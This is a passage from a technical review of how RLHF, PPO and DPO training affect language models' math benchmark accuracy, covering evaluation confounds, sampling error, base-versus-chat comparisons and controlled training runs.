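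The number of examples in the prompt can also change the measured gain. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma-2-9B solved 50% of GSM8K problems with no examples and 76% with three. The instruction-tuned version solved 86.5%, so the gain from post-training is 36.5 points over the first baseline and 10.5 over the second. Examples do not always help, though. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), they raised pass@20 on GSM8K from 57% to 74% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model but lowered it from 98% to 93% for Qwen3-8B.

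Evaluators can use a separate set of problems to choose the best prompt for each model, then keep that prompt unchanged for the test. If they also publish results under one common prompt, readers can see how much the choice of prompt mattered.

### Temperature and token limits

Training against a reward concentrates probability on fewer answers, so a trained model tends to have lower entropy than the model it started from, meaning its samples vary less. When both models are sampled at the same temperature, this alone can look like an improvement.

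Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each a choice between one right and one wrong continuation. If the starting model picks the right one 95% of the time at temperature 1, it gets the whole solution right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds at each step, from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, and raises accuracy to 97%. If RLHF only sharpened the distribution by that amount, it would show a gain of 37 points over the starting model at temperature 1, but no gain if the starting model's temperature were tuned to 0.5. Bai and colleagues searched over temperatures in their coding comparison for this kind of reason.

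Sampling temperature can change a model's measured accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine reasoning models and saw accuracy shift by up to 15 points, with better scores at higher temperatures. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that a DeepSeek R1 model solved only 38 to 44% of 100 GSM8K problems under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Changing the prompt format did not help, and the paper attributes the low score to greedy decoding, since public benchmarks of R1 sample at temperature 0.6. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) found most models fairly stable between 0.3 and 1.0, but not the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The safe procedure is to tune the temperature separately for each model, on problems outside the test.

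Evaluators also cap the number of tokens in an answer. If chat training makes answers longer, the cap cuts off more of them before the final result, and the trained model scores too low. If training makes answers shorter, the starting model's score is too low instead. In the GPT-3.5 tests, some of the June version's longer answers hit the cap before reaching a conclusion, and NVIDIA has suggested that the token budget explains one of its own results. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower caps reduced accuracy. Evaluators should raise the cap until very few answers hit it, and report the share that still do.

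### Leaked problems and random rewards

If benchmark problems were in a model's training data, the model recalls some of its correct answers. This contamination affects scores both before and after chat training, but the effects may not cancel out in the comparison, because chat training can make memorized answers easier or harder to bring out.

Wu and colleagues tested for test-set contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rate of word-for-word completion was zero.

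The contamination matters for interpreting a puzzling result. According to the covariance formula, random rewards should leave accuracy unchanged on average. But when Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

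Researchers disagree about why. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem, compares their rewards and clips each update to keep it small. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. In this case, the model tended to write solutions as Python-like code without running it, and the share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

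Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to contamination and, in part, to the chat template. The template had lowered the model's starting score, so much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to what it could already do without the template. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

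*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the clipping effect is too weak to explain the gains and that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. It argues instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because the model produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can also help on synthetic problems, so leakage does not fully explain the gains. They compared an OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused data. They trained each checkpoint 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

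Results varied widely between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 18% on average, but its best run finished at 80%. Training only once, or reporting only the best run, could therefore be very misleading.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate, calls the question open, and notes that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Ordinary training on checked answers can show a similar pattern. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, LIMR, built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024 against its base model's 20.7%, but 7.8% on AIME 2025 against the base model's 8.7%. Newer or freshly generated problems are the best protection against leaked test problems.

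A rise in math accuracy after training on a chat reward doesn't prove that the reward model scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with a spurious reward as a control. The paper's experiments used GRPO on math problems, and the results may not carry over to chat prompts and PPO, but the control would work in that setting too.

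### Math data in supervised fine-tuning

Developers often add worked math solutions to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the final model with the base model counts the effect of those solutions as part of RLHF's. That effect can be large. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.1% on MATH-500 and 12.3% on AIME 2024. OpenThinker, which other developers made from that model by supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 88.3% and 30.5%. A gain of that size could easily hide a loss from reward-model training.

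Pretraining data can also raise accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the OLMo 2 model's score on the synthetic problems rose from 2.5% to 13.5% early in mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. The cleanest baseline is therefore the SFT model immediately before RLHF begins. If the developer adds math data at the same time as the reward model, separating their effects requires a second run with the same data and no reward model.

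### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the problems that its designers could have written, so its score carries sampling error. If a model answers each of $n$ problems once and gets a fraction $p$ right, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way from the score. The difference between two independent scores of similar size has a standard error $\sqrt 2$ times that of a single score. GSM8K's released test set has 1,319 problems.

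| Benchmark | Problems | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed for significance, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 80% | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 70% | 3.6 points | 9.9 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 75% | 7.9 points | 21.9 points |

Running AIME many times reduces only one of the two sources of error described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Averaging $K$ answers per problem divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by $K$, but it doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of problems.

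If the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across problems, the standard error with 30 problems is 9.1 points for one answer each and never falls below 5.3, however many answers the evaluator draws. If the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, drawing more answers does not reduce the standard error, which stays at the 7.9 points in the table.

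Repeated runs are still worth doing. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between random seeds, and they recommend at least ten runs. Changing the computing cluster moved one model's score by 8 points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs per model on AIME 2025 and warns that two sets of five runs can disagree.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to steady the scores. In one of Miller's examples with true-or-false questions, it triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of problems. Published error bars may also be unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

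Paired comparisons are much tighter. A problem that is hard for a model before RLHF is usually hard for it afterwards, so much of the error from the choice of problems is common to both scores and cancels in the difference. With $\rho$ as the correlation between the two models' scores across problems,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_{\text{before}}\,\text{SE}_{\text{after}}}.$$

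Suppose a model solves 1,055 of the GSM8K problems before training and 1,028 after, a loss of 2.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of 1.6 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose that 60 problems went from right to wrong, 33 went from wrong to right, and the other 1,226 did not change. These per-problem results give a standard error of about $\sqrt{60+33}/1319$, or 0.7 points, so the loss is 2.8 standard errors.

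Averaging several answers per problem further reduces the error in a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models near 50% on HumanEval at 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points when the evaluator also averages repeated answers. The smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4. When Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software-engineering tasks, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers. A model before and after RLHF is the same kind of pair, so averaging repeated answers should reduce the error considerably.

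### What a trustworthy comparison reports

- The checkpoints immediately before and after reward-model training, and any math or code data added between them.
- The scoring program, the share of answers it could not read, and a hand check of a sample. For code, pass rates with and without the surrounding text.
- The prompt, examples and chat template for each model, and how the evaluators chose them.
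- The temperature for each model, the token limit, and the share of answers that hit it.
- Results on problems newer than the training data.
- Several training runs, and a control with random rewards if the claim is that the reward model taught the skill.
- The number of problems and of answers per problem, and the paired difference with its standard error.

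## Comparisons of released base and chat models

Many developers release both a base model and the chat model built from it, so anyone can compare their scores. When the prompt suits both versions, the chat model usually solves about as many math problems as the base model, and sometimes many more. Most of the large recorded drops come from tests that require an answer format the chat model does not normally use. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the reward model, because developers change many other things between the two versions.

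### GPT-4 on exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's base model with GPT-4 after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the law school admission test to sommelier certificates. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's abilities.

The largest fall among the math exams was on AP Calculus BC, a test of first-year university calculus, where the score went from 66.7% to 57.8%. The RLHF model got 26 of the 45 questions right instead of 30, a gap of less than one standard error for two independent scores. It also got three fewer questions right on SAT Math and one fewer on the AMC 10, a high-school competition. But it got four more right on the quantitative part of the GRE, three more on the AMC 12 and one more on AP Statistics. Over these six exams, each version answered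 142 of 233 questions correctly.

Each prompt contained worked questions from a similar exam, and both versions wrote an explanation for the new question before choosing a letter. That format suits a base model, so it may have lowered the RLHF model's score by a few points. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its prompts for those probably favored the RLHF model, which is better at following instructions.

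The RLHF scores match the ones OpenAI reports for GPT-4 without images, so both versions were probably given some questions without their figures. GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 GRE questions right with images and 27 without. On questions with missing figures, the score depends partly on whether the model guesses or declines to answer, and RLHF can change how often it guesses without changing its mathematical ability.

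The GPT-4 Technical Report does not compare the base and RLHF models on code. It gives scores of 67.0% on HumanEval and 92.0% on GSM8K only for the base model. OpenAI also included problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data, so the base model had already been trained on similar math problems.

### Llama 2 on GSM8K

Among open model families, people most often cite Meta's Llama 2 (2023) for a loss of math ability. Hi-archer reports in *The result for Llama 2 13B's GSM-8K (8-shot, CoT) is 77.4* that Meta's paper gives the 70-billion-parameter base model 56.8% on GSM8K. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent evaluation, got 56.4% with eight worked examples in the prompt.

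On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which used five examples, the same base model scored only 33.9%. A user, imone, noticed the gap and asked in *Is the gsm8k evaluated few-shot (no CoT)?* whether the prompt left out the step-by-step reasoning. *Adding Evaluation Results*, a score report attached to a compressed copy of the chat model, lists 18.7% on the same leaderboard. This 15-point difference may not reflect a loss from chat training, because the base model's two scores differ by 23 points with no change in its weights, and compression may have lowered the chat model's accuracy.

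The leaderboard's GSM8K test also treated chatty models unfairly. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the test cut off each answer at the first colon, so a model that began "Let's work through this step by step:" would lose its whole solution. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on that test and later did well on the hardest MATH problems. In *About GSM8K Scores*, the staff also told a user that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low, and that they had rerun those models.

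Some evidence points to a real decline. *Resprompt* (2023), a paper on how to write worked examples, reports a "non-trivial decline in reasoning accuracy" from the 70-billion-parameter base model to its chat version. It suggests testing reasoning on base models or models fine-tuned for reasoning.

Meta's later figures do not settle the matter. In a post, Hi-archer questions the 77.4% that Meta listed for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 when it released Llama 3. The Llama 2 paper reported 28.7% for that model, and the new score is well above that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the new score is probably a misprint.

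### Qwen2 and the 2025 releases

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored higher on math benchmarks after post-training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the base model 89.0% on GSM8K and 50.9% on MATH when prompted with four worked examples. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives the chat version 93.2% and 69.0% with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. The 18-point gain on MATH is larger than the 11-point gain from the Qwen2-72B base model to the next one, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 62.1%. The base and chat tests used different prompts, so part of the gain may come from the prompt.

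*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, a paper from researchers at M42 in Abu Dhabi, compares eight pairs of base and chat models, including 2025 releases such as Qwen3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their chat versions on GSM8K, and in five pairs the gap was at least 27 points. With eight examples, four chat models beat their base models and four trailed, none by more than 3.9 points.

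The large gaps are more likely to come from the required answer format than from lost ability. The chat models were told to put their reasoning and a short answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. Without examples, the chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, although they differ enormously in size. With eight examples, all four scored about 96% or 97%.

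The test also gave the base models more chances to be right, because it was scored by pass@20, which rewards varied answers. For the base models, the researchers used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each answer from a different likely first token. They sampled 20 answers from the chat models at a temperature of 0.05, so most of those answers were probably nearly identical. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's GSM8K score as 77.6% with four examples, while a Llama 3 base model of that size scored 95.4% with eight examples in the pass@20 test.

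On MATH-500, the gap between base and chat models depended on the scoring program. Qwen3-14B's chat version scored 10.8 points below its base model under a strict program, but 0.8 points below under Math-Verify, a more tolerant parser that Hugging Face later adopted for its leaderboard. Under Math-Verify, the three smallest chat models gained 5 to 31 points over their base models, while the five larger ones changed by −0.8 to +3.6 points, which is within sampling error for 500 problems. The researchers suggest that large base models have already learned much of the necessary reasoning.

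Base models also led on MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, and there seven of the eight still beat their chat versions, by 1 to 19 points, when the prompt included one example. But the gap was widest in categories such as risk and diagnosis, where many answers are small whole-number scores that 20 varied guesses could easily include. For Kimi K2, the gap was 35 points on diagnosis and under 2 points on physical measurements. The results without examples also probably contain a copying error, because two different 3-billion-parameter base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

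GSM8K no longer leaves much room to measure improvement from chat training. In *No Second Run* (2026), the base version of the 30-billion-parameter model 801-30B-A3B scored 92.8%, so a chat version could gain at most about 7 points, while a formatting problem could lower its score by 30 points.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Chat | Prompt and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | worked examples for both |
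| GPT-4 | six math exams pooled | 60.9% | 60.9% | worked examples for both |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 33.9% | 18.7% | five examples for both, chat model compressed |
| Qwen2-72B | GSM8K | 89.0% | 93.2% | base: four examples; chat: step-by-step prompt |
| Qwen2-72B | MATH | 50.9% | 69.0% | base: four examples; chat: step-by-step prompt |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, pass@20 | 97.7% | 67.0% | no examples, chat answers in JSON |
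| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, pass@20 | 96.2% | 97.4% | eight examples |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GSM8K, pass@20 | 96.6% | 69.9% | no examples, chat answers in JSON |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GSM8K, pass@20 | 97.1% | 95.8% | eight examples |
| Kimi K2 | GSM8K, pass@20 | 98.9% | 67.6% | no examples, chat answers in JSON |
| Kimi K2 | GSM8K, pass@20 | 97.9% | 95.8% | eight examples |
| SmolLM3-3B | MATH-500, pass@20 | 70.2% | 81.8% | tolerant parser |

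### What else changes between the two versions

To make the chat model, Alibaba first fine-tuned the base model on more than a million examples, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. These included worked math solutions filtered using known answers and reward models, and programs checked with unit tests.

The team then used DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, covering areas such as math, coding and logic. In each pair, the winning answer had passed the team's quality checks and the losing one had failed. After that, the team trained the model by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

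That reward model was not a pure chat reward model either, because the team added the DPO pairs to its training data, and in those pairs answers that passed the checks were preferred to answers that failed them. During reinforcement learning, the team prioritized prompts whose answers received widely varying scores. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that this speeds up learning, whether or not the reward model tracks correctness.

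The gap between a base and a chat score is therefore the sum of several effects, some of which may be negative. Qwen2-72B's 18-point gain on MATH could be a 25-point gain from supervised training and a 7-point loss from training against the reward model, or a 9-point gain from each. Math data can have a large effect. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* gives Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a math specialist of the same size, 84.0% on MATH, 15 points more than the general chat model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the specialist scored 69.4% and the general model 25.1%.

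Base models are also an imperfect baseline, because reward models can influence their pretraining data. Qwen2's chat and math models generated synthetic pretraining data for Qwen2.5, particularly in math and code, and a general reward model and a math reward model then filtered it.

Comparisons of base and chat models often change the prompt along with the model. Developers usually test base models on GSM8K with worked examples. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* uses four, and *Instella* (2025), a report on a 3-billion-parameter open model, uses eight. For chat models, *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's report on its own models, describes prompts without examples as generally more suitable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also uses no examples to test Llama 3 on MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems. Testing each model in the format that suits it is sensible, but the difference in scores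 then reflects both the training and the prompt.

Comparisons for code have the same problem, since HumanEval consists of unfinished functions to complete, a format that suits a base model better than a chat model. Qwen2.5's fine-tuning data included tested programs in nearly 40 languages, so a gain in coding between its base and chat versions could come from that data rather than from training against a reward model.

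### Where the large drops appear

A comparison of released models can still show the combined effect of supervised training, checked answers and the reward model on the model that people use. The 01.AI team uses its benchmarks to check that alignment training has not damaged the base model's abilities. For this check, the chat model should get its ordinary chat prompt and the base model its best few-shot prompt. The Qwen2-72B comparison comes close to this setup, and it shows a gain.

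Large drops may occur mainly when evaluators use base-style prompts. Llama 2's results on the old leaderboard fit this pattern, as do results on Hugging Face's second leaderboard, which put worked MATH problems in every model's prompt. On that test, chat versions sometimes scored considerably lower than their base models. Hugging Face attributed this to chat training making the models too wordy, but it gave that explanation before replacing its overly strict parser.

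OpenAI gave both the base and chat versions of GPT-4 worked examples, and the average score did not fall. In the M42 tests, the drops were large with no examples and only a few points with eight. A mismatch between the required answer format and the chat model's usual way of answering explains more of these cases than the number of examples does.

An evaluator who finds a large drop in accuracy can rerun the chat model with its ordinary chat prompt and a tolerant parser. If the drop disappears, the model kept the skill but didn't present its answers in the form the test required. If the drop remains, the model may have lost ability. The decline reported in *Resprompt* has not been checked this way, since the paper tested the Llama 2 chat model with prompts it had used on base models.

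## Controlled training runs measured on math

A controlled run starts from one checkpoint, changes only the preference training, and tests math before and after. This avoids most of the confusion that affects comparisons of released base and chat models. In the runs described here, PPO against an explicit reward model usually raised accuracy on GSM8K, even though the reward did not include an answer check. DPO and its relatives lowered accuracy more often than not, in one case by 25 points, though some runs raised it. Most of the runs date from 2024 and use models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Almost all are scored on grade-school problems, so they give little evidence about harder mathematics.

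### PPO with explicit reward models

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough of these experiments. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning, which solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems. Their main preference data was UltraFeedback, 60,908 answer pairs on varied prompts. GPT-4 had scored the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, so a correct solution was preferred only if GPT-4 rated it higher.

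The team trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone. They trained two more on about 260,000 pairs that combined UltraFeedback with four other general datasets and PRM800k, a set of 6,949 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect math solution. They then ran PPO for one pass over the prompts with each reward model.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K after PPO, mixed prompts |
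|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 60.5% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |

All eight PPO runs finished above 46.0%, but some of the gains are uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team tested on 200 problems instead of the full 1,319. At that size, the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the 12-point gain is 2.4 standard errors and the 5-point gain is only one. The runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models also used a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05), so part of those models' advantage may come from stronger optimization.

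Scores on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model ranks answer pairs correctly, did not predict the effect on math. The reward model with the highest score produced the lowest GSM8K score after PPO.

Best-of-16 sampling from Tülu 2, without PPO, raised accuracy by 14.5 to 21.5 points, so these reward models must have tended to score Tülu 2's correct solutions above its wrong ones. By the covariance formula, optimizing those scores on math prompts should raise accuracy. PPO achieved only part of that possible gain. Its prompts were mostly not math problems, so much of any improvement in math had to come from training on other subjects.

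The team tested this by running PPO in separate runs on random UltraFeedback prompts, math questions mined from chat data, and GSM8K's training problems, giving the policy only the questions each time. With GSM8K problems, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best run reached 62%. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model produced worse results with both kinds of math prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts it had been trained on. Adding math and code questions to the general prompts, as in the last column of the table, changed GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.5 points, or three problems out of 200.

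### The same preference data with DPO

Ivison and colleagues also trained Tülu 2 with DPO in separate runs on 14 preference datasets. Their reasoning score averages results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The score was 47.8 before DPO. It rose with seven datasets, fell with six and stayed the same with one. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from UltraFeedback, and the largest loss, 1.8 points, from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences.

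The correct and incorrect math solutions in PRM800k raised the score by 1.9 points. Two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, raised it by 2.4 and 2.6 points. Such small differences mean little, because when the team cut two of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, one score rose by 1.6 points and the other fell by 2.0.

On five of the datasets, the team compared DPO with PPO directly, using the same pairs for both.

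| Preference data | Reasoning score after DPO | Reasoning score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 |

PPO never finished below the starting score, and it led DPO by 1.3 points on average. Most of that lead comes from Nectar, a synthetic dataset. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning when the prompt contained no worked examples, so the gain may come partly from a change in how the model answers. However, the GSM8K test gave every model eight worked examples.

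The results were less favorable when the team repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B. Supervised fine-tuning gave a reasoning score of 58.6. DPO lowered it to 56.2 and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 57.0, while PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 60.8. With the mixed prompts, that last setup scored only 40.6. Coding and truthfulness also fell sharply, so the whole run probably went wrong. The team had reused the settings from Tülu 2 and notes that some longer PPO runs collapsed entirely.

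### DPO-style methods on GSM8K

The largest recorded drops in math accuracy come from methods that train directly on preference pairs. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token. The paper tested SimPO and eight other methods on four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the two "Base" settings, the researchers first fine-tuned a base model on 200,000 chat dialogues. The two "Instruct" settings began from finished chat models. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. Llama-3-Instruct wrote new answers, and a small reward model, PairRM, ranked them. The last column of the table shows the results when a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, ranked the answers instead. Methods marked "yes" add a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

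| Method | Likelihood term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| DPO | no | 21.8% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| R-DPO | no | 18.1% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| SimPO | no | 22.2% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| IPO | no | 27.1% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 58.2% | 56.3% |
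| KTO | no | 38.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
| RRHF | yes | 4.8% | 37.8% | 44.3% | 66.1% | 58.7% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.7% | 39.7% | 48.8% | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| CPO | yes | 33.1% | 38.7% | 46.9% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| ORPO | yes | 42.2% | 36.9% | 50.0% | 64.6% | 66.7% |

With the original labels, GSM8K accuracy fell in 29 of 36 runs. The other seven runs, all in the two Base settings, gained accuracy, and six of them used methods with a likelihood term. On Llama-3-Instruct, accuracy fell 1 to 4 points with those methods and 10 to 25 points with the others. The better labels reduced most of the losses, but no method regained the starting score.

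The test may have exaggerated some of the drop in scores. *SimPO* followed the protocol of Hugging Face's old leaderboard, whose GSM8K test cut answers off at the first colon, and the paper names mismatched chat templates as a possible cause of the losses. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more on a second test, which gave no worked examples. Its score fell from 78.5% to 57.4% after SimPO training, a drop of 21 points, compared with 13 on the leaderboard test.

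That second test also showed how much the learning rate (the size of each training step) matters. AlpacaEval 2, the chat measure, uses a language model as judge and reports how often a model's answers beat a GPT-4 model's, after correcting for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
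| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

GSM8K accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is within sampling error, over the first 19 points of chat improvement, and by almost 20 points over the next 9. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B had no such loss. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to as much as 72.4%, while its GSM8K score started at 87.4% and stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% at three learning rates. With DPO, its GSM8K score was 88.5%. The paper does not explain why the two model families differ.

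### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

A reward that misjudges math is one possible reason for these drops in accuracy, but DPO's loss function can also cause them when every label is right. The function depends only on the margin between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing answers, and that margin can grow while both fall, as long as the losing answer's falls faster.

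Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which a change to the model's weights raises each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

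where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose the gradients have lengths 10 and 11 and point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95. The overlap is 104.5, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes by $-4.5C$ and the rejected one's by $-16.5C$. The margin has grown by $12C$, as the loss requires, and both answers have become rarer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes this outcome more common.

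Step-by-step math produces pairs with a large overlap. Suppose two solutions are identical except that one has 2 + 2 = 4 and the other has 2 + 2 = 5. The tokens before the difference cancel out of the update. At the difference, training raises the probability of "4" and lowers that of "5". If both solutions then continue with the same words, training raises the probability of those words after "4" and lowers it after "5". The network represents the two contexts in almost the same way, so lowering the probability in one also lowers it in the other. If the downward push is stronger, the correct solution as a whole loses probability. Yuan and colleagues proved that, in simplified settings, the overlap grows with the number of tokens the two answers share.

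Accuracy does not suffer if the lost probability goes to other correct solutions. However, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They attributed the effect to similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Measures based on shared tokens did not reliably identify the harmful pairs, so similar wording in two solutions suggests a possible problem but does not establish one.

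A single training step need not cause this problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers similar in meaning, and lowered that of the rejected answer. The paper suggests that these side effects accumulate over larger datasets. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that after full training, the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers had fallen across the test set.

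Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, separated the effect of the loss from that of the reward. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in which the winner had the right final answer and the loser a wrong one. Plain DPO on these pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, even though the probability of the winning solutions fell during training. When the loss also included a likelihood term for the winners, their probability rose and accuracy reached 73.1%. Three more rounds with newly generated pairs brought it to 81.6%. The same method raised accuracy on MATH from 12.5% to 20.8%. Plain DPO therefore did not use much of the information in perfectly labeled pairs.

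The likelihood term does not always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to repeated rounds of DPO on math and got a less accurate model, even though the preferred answers had a higher average log-probability at one point in training (−126 with the term, −166 without it). In *SimPO*, the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

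PPO has some protection against this failure because a policy that shifts toward bad answers starts to write them, and the reward model then scores them. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it lacks this correction.

### Online recipes that regenerate the pairs

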